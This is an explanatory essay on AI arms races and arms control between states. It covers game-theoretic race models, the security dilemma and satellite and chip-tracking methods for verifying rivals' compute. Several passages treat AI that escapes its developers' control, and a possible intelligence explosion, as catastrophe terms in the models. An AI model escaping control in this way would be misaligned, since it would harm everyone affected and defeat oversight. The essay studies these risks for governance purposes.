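# Arms control and competition in advanced AI between states that cannot verify each other

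## What is different about arms control for advanced AI?

Arms control is cooperation between potential enemies to limit their arms or how they use them. The United States practised it for decades, first with the Soviet Union and then with Russia. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). Scholars now ask whether the United States and China could do something similar for advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, which write software, solve research problems and are increasingly used in military planning. One difficulty is that nuclear treaties limit objects that satellites can photograph and inspectors can count, while the core of an AI system is a computer file.

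### Arms races and the security dilemma

In an arms race, two or more states enlarge or improve their forces in response to each other. An arms race can start without an aggressor. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, traced the problem to the lack of any authority above states that could make and enforce law between them. Without such an authority, much of what a state does for its own safety makes some other state less safe, which is the security dilemma.

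Jervis's example is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet of that size could also raid coasts and cut off trade, so it threatened Germany's colonies and commerce whatever the British intended. When Germany built a powerful navy, Britain objected that it could only be a weapon aimed at Britain. Jervis thinks the British were right about that but often overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked to Germany. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later article on his argument, argues that this is how states with fundamentally compatible goals still end up in competition and at war.

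According to the abstract of *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, the dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. AI blurs that difference because, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, it could improve cybersecurity but is also a potent tool for undermining it. A state that hears of a rival's progress in AI can't tell from that alone whether the rival will use it for defence or attack.

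Whether an AI race is already under way is debatable. Rendall and colleagues find that a story of two superpowers in a race has taken hold in the United States, but judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

### What counts as arms control

The most widely used definition of arms control comes from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), and Michael Krepon quotes it in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). They start by observing that a state's military relation with potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides want to avoid a war that neither intends, keep down the costs and risks of the competition, and limit the violence if war comes. None of these aims requires fewer weapons, and in *The Future of Arms Control* (1961), Schelling thought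 it unclear whether the level of armament would necessarily fall.

Other definitions from the same years differ in scope. Robert Bowie's covers any agreement among several powers to regulate some aspect of their military capability. A broader reading also includes parallel restraint, where two states hold back without signing anything. Donald Brennan added the test that a control measure should reduce the hazards of existing arms policies by more than the risk the measure itself introduces. This test is demanding for AI because monitoring strict enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets to the monitoring side (the transparency-security trade-off). All of these definitions require more than one state. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* treats "unilateral arms control" as a contradiction in terms, though one state may take a first step in the hope that its rival will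 match it.

Monitoring means collecting information about what another state does, such as by photographing a missile base from a satellite. Verification means judging whether that information, along with everything else the monitoring state knows, fits the terms of the agreement. Even good monitoring may not be enough to make that judgment. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from the outside and couldn't be told apart in photographs, although the treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20. Experts developed a detector that distinguished them by the neutrons coming from their warheads.

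The detector worked because trained experts could independently check its physical measurements against objective standards. Fujimoto and Benz argue that nobody has an equivalent for AI. Researchers are trying to reverse-engineer AI systems into parts people can understand, but their methods do not yet yield evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

### What an AI capability is made of

Chips supply compute, the capacity to do the many arithmetic operations that AI requires. Data are the text, code, images and practice tasks from which a system learns. Algorithms are the methods of learning, and as researchers improve them, which is called algorithmic progress, the same capability takes less compute. Skilled people develop those methods and keep the machines working. Together these produce the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone who copies the weights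 needs only chips to run the model.

Rendall and colleagues describe deep learning, the approach that has dominated the field for at least a decade, as a way of turning ever more data and computing power into steadily better performance. This is one reason proposals for AI arms control so often focus on computing power. The other is that chips are physical goods, which makes them easier to track than ideas.

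Training produces a model's weights. In its basic form, a computer gives the system a piece of text, compares the system's guess at the next fragment with the real one, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this trillions of times. Running the model uses the weights, without changing them, to answer a question or carry out a task. A common rule of thumb, which assumes a model uses all its weights at every step, is that a model with *N* weights takes about 6*N* FLOP per fragment of text to train and about 2*N* FLOP per fragment to run, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Training a hypothetical model with one trillion weights on 20 trillion fragments would therefore take 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Writing one fragment of an answer would take 2 × 10¹² FLOP, which is 60 trillion times less. Training on this scale is one long job for a very large group of chips,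 while running the model can be split into small jobs shared among many data centres.

In practice, training a model and running it overlap. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, describes reinforcement learning as a primary training method, in which models learn through trial and error and receive rewards for passing tests. Each trial involves running the model, so a building full of chips that run a model may be serving customers or training the model's successor.

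### A missile, an enrichment plant and a model

Set beside two objects that arms controllers know well, an AI model is odd in nearly every respect that matters to an inspector.

| | Long-range missile | Uranium enrichment plant | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Tens of tonnes | Halls with thousands of centrifuges | A file; a trillion weights at one byte each fill one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive |
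| Speed of copying | A factory must build each one anew | Years of construction | About 13 minutes per terabyte over a link of ten gigabits a second |
| Civilian use | Little, though space rockets share the technology | Fuel for power reactors | Very wide, from office work to science |
| Visible traces | Factories, test flights, launch sites | Buildings, special equipment, particles of uranium | Almost none for the file; large data centres and their power supply for the training |

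The enrichment plant is the closer analogy to advanced AI, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material and what matters is how their owner uses them. Unlike the plant, a model's weights can leave the data centre that produced them, and a thief who copies them leaves the original in place.

Fujimoto and Benz, who draw on a 2023 essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, list further differences from nuclear weapons. Governments led the development of the bomb, but private companies drive AI and may undervalue the national interest. AI is also digital and advances in "small laboratories and computing clusters", while nuclear weapons need heavy infrastructure. Nuclear weapons evolved over decades, whereas AI may change while diplomats are still negotiating.

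The remark about small laboratories applies better to algorithms than to the strongest models. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations scientific panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China roughly 15%. Because machines on that scale are physical and controlled by few parties, AI is much easier to detect during development than as a finished product.

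Biological weapons may be a closer precedent than nuclear ones. Fujimoto and Benz name three obstacles that have kept the Biological Weapons Convention from gaining a formal verification regime: many governments and companies are involved, research skills have spread around the world, and most of the techniques have both peaceful and hostile uses. They expect verification to be even harder for military AI, because software is intangible and changes fast.

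### Four things a rival may not see

A state can be uncertain about what AI systems a rival has built, how it uses them, how fast it is advancing and what it intends. The state can know a lot about one of these and almost nothing about the others.

Analysts can count a state's planes and missiles, but its AI is harder to measure. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting" and consider existing assessments of its capabilities imprecise and frequently off target. Two governments can look at the same model and reach different views of the balance of power.

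Public releases also do not reveal the strongest models that a laboratory holds. In August 2026 the American company Anthropic published a risk report that disclosed an internal system called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the system appeared more powerful than Mythos, the company's top model line, and that Anthropic had no plan to release it. The newsletter thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's description of Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and adds that the step was smaller than an earlier jump between two Claude models. Even so, an observer who judged Anthropic by its products would have underestimated its capabilities until the company chose to publish the report. Larger gaps may exist, since Mills reported in November that unnamed sources credited both Anthropic and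 OpenAI with unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, but outsiders have little means to check this claim.

A government may not know much more about the companies on its own soil. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a scheme in which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. Tanner and colleagues stress that the scheme is voluntary and that the order disclaims mandatory licensing. The scheme would probably miss models that developers never intend to release.

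Even if a state knew every AI model its rival had, it would not know which of them select targets, because a model can be moved from office work to military command without changing its weights. Fujimoto and Benz report that defence contractors have partnered with prominent AI companies to develop military applications of the companies' most advanced models.

Because AI advances quickly, any inventory goes out of date. Rendall and colleagues consider the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn do the same. If that happened, one state might gain a decisive advantage very quickly. They note that others doubt this, some because espionage could make any lead short-lived. Even a mistaken fear of a rival's sudden advance could make a state quick to strike in a crisis.

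Intentions are the hardest to observe, because a state that wants to sell software and a state that wants to dominate could use the same training cluster. Jervis adds that even a correct judgment of a state's intentions may become outdated, because new leaders come to power, values shift, and no government can bind its successors to its chosen course.

*Arms Races and Cooperation*, which draws its examples from 19th- and 20th-century arms races that did not end in war, identifies four sources of uncertainty: deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control. All four apply to AI. Control may be especially difficult because private companies own the strongest models, and a government's promise is only as reliable as its control over those companies.

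### Containment, deterrence and bounding

A state that wants to restrain a rival under these conditions has three broad strategies, which it can also combine.

Containment means holding the rival back by denying it chips, models or know-how. For example, an American rule of October 2022 required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. A state can contain a rival without much insight into its intentions, but it needs to know which inputs the rival lacks, where chips go after they are sold, and how soon the rival could make its own or get by with fewer through better algorithms.

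Deterrence means preventing an act by credibly threatening to make it fail or to make the consequences outweigh the gains. A government might warn that it will answer an AI-run cyberattack on its power grid with a comparable attack. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would extend deterrence to the development of AI, with states threatening to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. The state making the threat has to recognise the act, identify who was responsible and know what they would hate to lose. The rival must also know which acts would trigger a response and believe the threat, or it has no reason to hold back.

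Bounding means keeping the competition within limits on scale, pace or use, without ending it. For example, two states might agree that neither will conduct a training run above 10²⁷ FLOP. To rely on that, each needs to know how much compute the other has and how much of it goes into a single run. A limit on pace would require knowledge of how quickly the rival's models improve, including any algorithmic progress that a count of chips would miss. A limit on use would require some knowledge of how the rival's armed forces use their systems. The certainty a state needs depends on how much a breakout, a secret or sudden advance beyond the limit, would harm it if it kept its word. Long before AI, Jervis argued that a state that can survive a rival's cheating on an arms agreement can wait to see what the rival does.

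## Why would states race when both might gain from restraint?

Whether a state can safely wait and see, as Jervis suggested, depends on how it fares when both sides hold back, when both race and when only one does. Game theorists assign numbers to these outcomes. Suppose two states each choose between restraint and racing without seeing the other's choice. The table shows the value of each outcome to one state, and the payoffs are the same for its rival.

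| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in an assurance game | 3 | 2 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

In the assurance game, both states like mutual restraint best, but restraining alone is the worst outcome for either. If mutual restraint is worth 4 to a state, racing while its rival restrains itself is worth 3, mutual racing is worth 2, and restraining alone is worth 0, then its best choice depends on *p*, the probability that its rival restrains itself. Restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is better only if *p* is greater than 2/3. A state that thinks its rival is only 50% likely to restrain itself will therefore race, even though it would prefer mutual restraint.

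Suppose a state gets 5 if it races alone, 4 if both states hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, racing is worth 2 + 3*p* on average and holding back is worth 4*p*. Racing is worth more for every value of *p*, so both states race and get 2 each when they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance about the rival's intentions doesn't help, because a state that was certain its rival would hold back would still race. Only a change in the payoffs would help, for example if the rival could detect a breakout and respond before it brought much gain.

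### Which game states think they are in

The two games differ only in the value to a state of racing while the other holds back. That value depends on how much the state expects to gain by being first and how likely it thinks a rushed system is to cause a disaster that would also harm the winner.

A government that expects a huge prize and little danger from racing is in a prisoner's dilemma. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will be "the ruler of the world", and in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the payoffs this view implies and confirm that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does.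 They think the view is mistaken because it may overestimate the prize and ignores that racing makes the rival more likely to race and leaves less time for caution.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) summarises a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that changes from a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game once the harm from AI that escapes its makers' control exceeds the advantage of moving first. Mutual restraint is then stable, meaning that neither state gains by abandoning it alone, but mutual racing can be stable too.

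### How small doubts can unravel restraint

Two states that both prefer mutual restraint may still race. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two players who simultaneously decide whether to acquire new weapons, each knowing its own propensity to arm but not the other's. Each player most likely prefers mutual restraint but would arm if it expected the other to, and there is a small chance that it would arm regardless. Baliga and Sjöström found conditions under which the only equilibrium is an arms race with probability one.

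Suppose, for example, that the payoffs are those of the assurance game, except that the value of racing alone varies from state to state, with every value between 3 and 4.05 equally likely. Only states above 4 race no matter what, and they make up about 5% of possible rivals. But a state at 3.95 is barely willing to hold back, so a 5% chance of meeting one of these rivals is enough to make it race. By the same calculation as before, every state above 3.9 races, which is 14% of them. Since every state can work this out, those above 3.67 race as well, leaving only 63% that might hold back. Even the most peaceable state needs a two-thirds chance that its rival will hold back, so they all race, though 95% of them would have preferred mutual restraint.

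Baliga and Sjöström call this a multiplier effect in the abstract of another version of *Arms Races and Negotiations*. The example works only if many states are close to the borderline. If the other 95% all valued racing alone at exactly 3, each could be 95% confident that its rival would hold back, and restraint would survive. The outcome therefore depends on how nervous a typical rival is, as well as how many rivals are determined to dominate.

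Baliga and Sjöström also find that if players determined to race are rare enough, letting the players talk first can bring the probability of an arms race close to zero, even though they lose nothing by talking and aren't bound by what they say. This is one reason to take signals of restraint seriously when nobody can verify them.

The spiral also depends on the technology. Using a later model, Baliga and Sjöström found in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2019) that one side's aggression encourages the other's when conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, a tougher stance by one side makes the other more inclined to back off. People who expect a decisive AI lead assume a large first-mover advantage, but conflict between two nuclear powers would do serious damage.

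### Why knowing more about a rival can raise the danger

States can also race to different degrees by choosing how much safety work to skip. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the model that most later work starts from.

In one model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

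Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and each loss that it turns into a win is worth *s* × *e*. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the one case out of *n* that it would have won anyway. Each team therefore chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*), where the two effects balance, or full safety if that number exceeds 1. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

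If each team knows only its own capability, the risk under the same settings rises to 33%. Each team then sets its safety at half its capability, so weaker teams take more risk. If both teams' capabilities are public, the risk is 42%. The leader then sets its safety equal to its lead, so with a lead of 0.1 it accepts a 90% chance of disaster.

Secrecy is safer here because any reckless winner must be weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. With public information, two closely matched strong teams take as much risk as two weak ones.

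Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information, but it doesn't hold for all values of *e* and *µ*. With both at 0.5, meaning milder enmity and more to gain from cutting corners, their formulas give a risk of 67% with public information and 78% with private information. Total ignorance is safest in every case, though no government can choose not to know its own capability. More competitors usually increase the risk. With *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2 again, going from two teams to five raises the risk under total ignorance from zero to 60%.

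The model also assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption for two states by making a state's chance of winning depend on its lead and on a number *m*, which they call decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6, and 98% if *m* is 20.

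In the model, public information has two opposing effects. States that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover they are close cut corners to get ahead. As luck becomes more important, cutting corners gives less advantage, and the second effect fades quickly. In the plotted case, with a maximum capability of 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, secrecy is more dangerous than public information until *m* rises above 6, where the order reverses.

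It's unclear which side of that line AI falls on. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is hard to quantify, but expect it to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one. The next model in a series, trained with more compute by familiar methods, seems to fit that description. Superintelligence may not, if it requires new ideas. They think decisiveness rose during the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries still published key results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States went on to spend heavily to build the bomb quickly.

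The other historical cases in Emery-Xu and colleagues' paper suggest that better information about a rival can either slow a race or speed it up. In the 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile force while keeping it hidden, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets might have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States, believing itself behind, built as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviets' 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Better information might have prevented this build-up. In contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 publicly revealed a close race and pushed President Eisenhower to speed up a satellite project that he had given low priority. These cases illustrate the model but barely test it, since the paper uses only one case for each combination of gap and secrecy, chosen by Emery-Xu and colleagues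 themselves, and a satellite launch carried little risk of a shared disaster.

These results are also limited for arms control because neither model contains an agreement. The information in them is about how capable a rival is, not whether it keeps a promise. Evidence of compliance would raise *p* in the assurance game and make restraint easier. But because of the transparency-security trade-off, an inspection that proves compliance may also reveal to the rival that the race is close.

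### When the size of the disaster makes no difference

Tan argues that a shared disaster, however terrible, would not frighten everyone into stopping, at least once the race to AGI is under way.

In Tan's model, the state that deploys AGI first pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and the leader gains its value *V*. Otherwise, each state loses *D* in a disaster. If the winner takes everything, the leader can expect *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and the follower −(1 − *π*)*D*. The disaster term is the same for both, so it cancels when a state compares the two. Leading is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/*π*, however large *D* is.

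If *I* is 1, *π* is one half and *D* is 10, a state prefers to lead once AGI is worth more than 2, but leading breaks even only when AGI is worth 12. If AGI is worth 6, the leader expects to lose 3 and the follower expects to lose 5, so each state would rather deploy first at a loss than follow and lose more. Tan calls the range between 2 and 12 the "suicide region". If *D* rises to 100, the region extends from 2 to 102.

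In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a state that refrains from a first strike survives if its rival also refrains, so the damage from war counts only against attacking. With the same numbers, the threshold would be 12 instead of 2. In Tan's AGI race, waiting does not protect a state, because its rival deploys anyway.

A state has more reason to race if it distrusts its rival's engineers. Suppose it gives its own system a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 45%. If *D*, the harm from a disaster, is 10, the state will deploy once AGI is worth more than 1, and if *D* is 20, it will deploy for any positive value. The states most afraid of a disaster would therefore be in the greatest hurry to deploy. For the same reason, Tan doubts that a limited accident would slow the race by itself.

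Tan recommends changing the payoffs. With *D* at 10, guaranteeing the loser about 45% of the prize would delay deployment until deploying was worthwhile for the two states combined. Alternatively, the leader could post collateral worth twice *D*, though Tan concedes this is impossible if *D* is global ruin. Verification would reduce the pressure to race in the early stages, but a state that saw its rival about to finish might rush out an unsafe system, which could limit how long a verified pause holds.

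However, the comparison between leading and following leaves out the case in which neither state deploys, which is worth 0 to each and so is better than losing 3 or 5. A state that was sure its rival would hold off would hold off too. The suicide region therefore looks a lot like an assurance game in which each side already assumes the other will deploy. Tan writes that the model takes the opponent's acceleration as the default, and accepts that reliable proof that a rival cannot deploy would bring the disaster back into the calculation.

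Tan also finds the model consistent with how the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 amid expert warnings. This is weak support, because governments that didn't believe the warnings would have acted the same way.

### When a moratorium is in a state's interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They model two states that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. They assume that a racing winner causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, and a pausing winner never does. The rest depends on four variables:

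- the capability gap between the two states, *Δ*
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the loser gets nothing
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, measured against a safe win worth 1
- technological uncertainty, *σ*, which makes the outcome of the race less predictable.

If two equally capable states both pause, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, each has an even chance of winning safely, for an expected payoff of 0.5. If only one races, its chance of winning rises to 82%, and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). That falls below 0.5 once *C* exceeds about 1.6, so the mutual pause is stable if losing control would be at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Roussel and colleagues' formulas also give the value of *C* at which a state would pause even while its rival raced.

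| Equally capable states | Cost *C* at which a state pauses if its rival pauses | Cost *C* at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller prize, low uncertainty (*W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if *C* is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. In between, they are in an assurance game, where the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to pause.

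Unequal states can end up in a fourth situation. If the leader's advantage is 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that a state gains by cutting corners, the leader is willing to pause once the cost reaches about 1.4, even if the laggard races. The laggard isn't willing to pause until the cost reaches 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a last chance to overtake.

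*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a laboratory game who lagged behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The participants did not face the stakes that governments do. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, avoids the risky technology unless it catches up.

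### Why the models disagree

Tan's model differs from Roussel and colleagues' moratorium model mainly in whether holding back reduces the danger. In Tan's model, the rival deploys regardless, so waiting leaves the danger unchanged. In the moratorium model, a mutual pause removes the danger, and a pause by one state reduces it because that state still wins 18% of the time.

That last assumption is generous. The "pause" in this model is slower development with full safety, and a state that stopped altogether could hardly win against one that raced. If the chance of winning from a lone pause were zero, a state in the top row of the table would expect −0.15*C* from pausing and 0.425 − 0.15*C* from racing. The cost of catastrophe would then cancel, as it does for Tan, and pausing alone would not be justified however large *C* was. A mutual pause would still be stable if *C* were above about 2.3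 and each state could be confident that the other would pause.

Each state's estimate of the danger is also an input to the models. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising, citing a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatories, a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit. But a government can sign a declaration about catastrophic risk and still think the prize is worth the risk. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who lack concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, and they quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!". A leader who believes both that the danger is fictional and that the winner takes all is clearly in the prisoner's dilemma.

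Incidentally, the same scepticism about superintelligence would make a preventive attack on a rival's AI programme less likely.

### Is it a race between states?

All of these models treat each competitor as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that policy comes from many people playing "nested games". An American president, for example, faces an election every four years and may reject a pause that would serve the country over twenty years. Companies also have their own reasons to continue. Tan's examples of competitors who race because they distrust each other on safety are Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who run rival companies in the same country. A moratorium could be in the interest of both states and still fail because neither government is able or willing to impose it at home.

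"Arms race" may also be the wrong label. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is set on racing to superintelligence, and cite Katja Grace's essay *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023) and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026).

Calling the competition a race can make a race more likely. In the assurance game at the start of this section, American leaders will race if they think China is less than two-thirds likely to hold back, and talk of a race could lead them to think so. Chinese leaders who see them racing will then have good reason to race too, even if they had not planned to.

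## What can a state learn about a rival's AI without its consent?

American leaders have ways to judge whether China is racing besides taking Chinese officials' word for it. States watch each other with national technical means, such as satellites, which work without the other side's help. They also read what the rival publishes, follow its trade and recruit spies. Harack, Trager and colleagues find in *Verification for International AI Governance* that unilateral methods can show a rival's activity in broad terms, such as its investment in compute and power, but are of limited use for learning what its computers are doing.

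Most of the public evidence on accuracy comes from civilian analysts who use commercial images. Intelligence agencies probably do better, but they don't publish their error rates.

### What satellites can see

Large AI data centres are hard to disguise because they must get rid of so much heat. The research institute Epoch AI explains in its *Methodology* that it recognises them by their cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The number and size of the fans indicate how much heat the site can remove, and so how much power its computers use. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit. It expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

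Errors are larger when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside, even though they house tens of thousands of AI chips.

A state can also use a series of satellite images to check a company's claims. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* shows that the foundations were still unfinished less than three weeks earlier and the steel was only nearing completion around August.

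Thermal images help show whether a site is running. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest looking for buildings that stay in a narrow temperature range all day. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can pick out heat sources about 3.5 metres across. But heat doesn't reveal what the computers are for. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a thermal image of a 700 MW cryptocurrency mining site, which is larger than many AI data centres.

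Power equipment is visible too. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the size of a new substation suggested a capacity of about 150 MW, which matched the local utility's figure. Photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had permits for only 15. Meter readings would be more precise, but a foreign government could get them only with the utility's cooperation or by stealing them.

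Small data centres are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that satellites can reliably detect sites only above about 10 MW, which is enough to power computing capacity equal to roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. An image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size. A 1 MW site uses the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and a 0.1 MW site fits in a shipping container. The 10 MW limit comes from a single public analysis, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

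### From cooling fans to a training run

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates the capacity of a data centre in Inner Mongolia owned by the Chinese company Huawei. Epoch AI judges whether a building is operating from signs such as the blur of moving fans, water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. Another building came into use between June and August 2026, and the estimated power for the site's computing equipment rose from 87 to 170 MW.

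Dividing that power by what each chip needs, including its share of the other equipment, gives an estimate of the number of chips. In its general method, Epoch AI multiplies a chip's own power by 1.74 to account for that equipment. If each chip used 800 watts, a figure assumed here only for illustration, 170 MW would supply 170,000,000 ÷ (800 × 1.74), or about 122,000 chips. Epoch AI's estimate, which accounts for the speed of Huawei's chips, is 81,000 H100-equivalents with a combined peak of 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second.

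The size of a training run is that peak speed multiplied by the share of it that the chips achieve in practice and by the length of the run in seconds. The low and high columns below apply Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 to the power estimate. The share of peak speed and the length of the run are assumptions, because satellites cannot observe either.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for computing equipment | 121 MW | 170 MW | 238 MW |
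| Chips, at 800 watts each | 87,000 | 122,000 | 171,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 58,000 | 81,000 | 113,000 |
| Peak operations per second | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 2.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Length of run | 60 days | 90 days | 180 days |
| Size of training run | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The high figure is about 12 times the low one. The power estimate accounts for a factor of two, and the remaining factor of six comes from how the owner runs the site. If two states had agreed on a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP per run, the images would not show whether a run at Horinger could exceed it.

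The true uncertainty is probably larger, since the table is based on the assumptions that Epoch AI has identified the chips correctly and that every chip at the site is used for the same run. Horinger's chips provide about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while the Google chips described in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* provide about 840, so mistaking one type for the other could change the result by a factor of 1.8.

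### Following chips from the factory

Chip production and sales records can reveal compute that satellites miss. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. According to the paper, analysts could probably trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for, which puts a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The records are vaguer for Huawei's chips, because Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) for chip ownership assigns them all to Chinese customers as a group.

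Estimates of China's AI chip production depend heavily on which input the analyst counts. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated that 20,000 silicon wafers a month would be enough for millions of Huawei's AI processors a month. That many wafers would take up under half of the advanced capacity it expected China's main chipmaker to have by the end of 2025. But an analyst who counted only wafers would have overestimated Huawei's output, because each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which China has struggled to make. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028.

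Even an accurate count of chips can overstate a rival's computing power if the chips perform worse than their specifications. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the improvement from Huawei's first Ascend 910 chip to the 910B was smaller than advertised. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and buggy, so developers prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them.

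Chinese developers can also rent American chips in foreign data centres through cloud providers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that estimates of the chips China makes and buys are reasonably good, but that the amount it rents is unknown. If the providers track it, they don't appear to share the figure with the US government. Satellite images of China would miss this compute, and a count of chips by owner would attribute it to American companies.

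### Published models, leaks and spies

Published models are the most direct evidence of what a rival can do, because anyone can test them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that leading Chinese companies increasingly release open models, which gives foreign governments some insight into their work. Papers may also describe training methods and the number of chips. But companies decide what to publish and when, and Anthropic's Model 2 shows that a company may not publish its best system.

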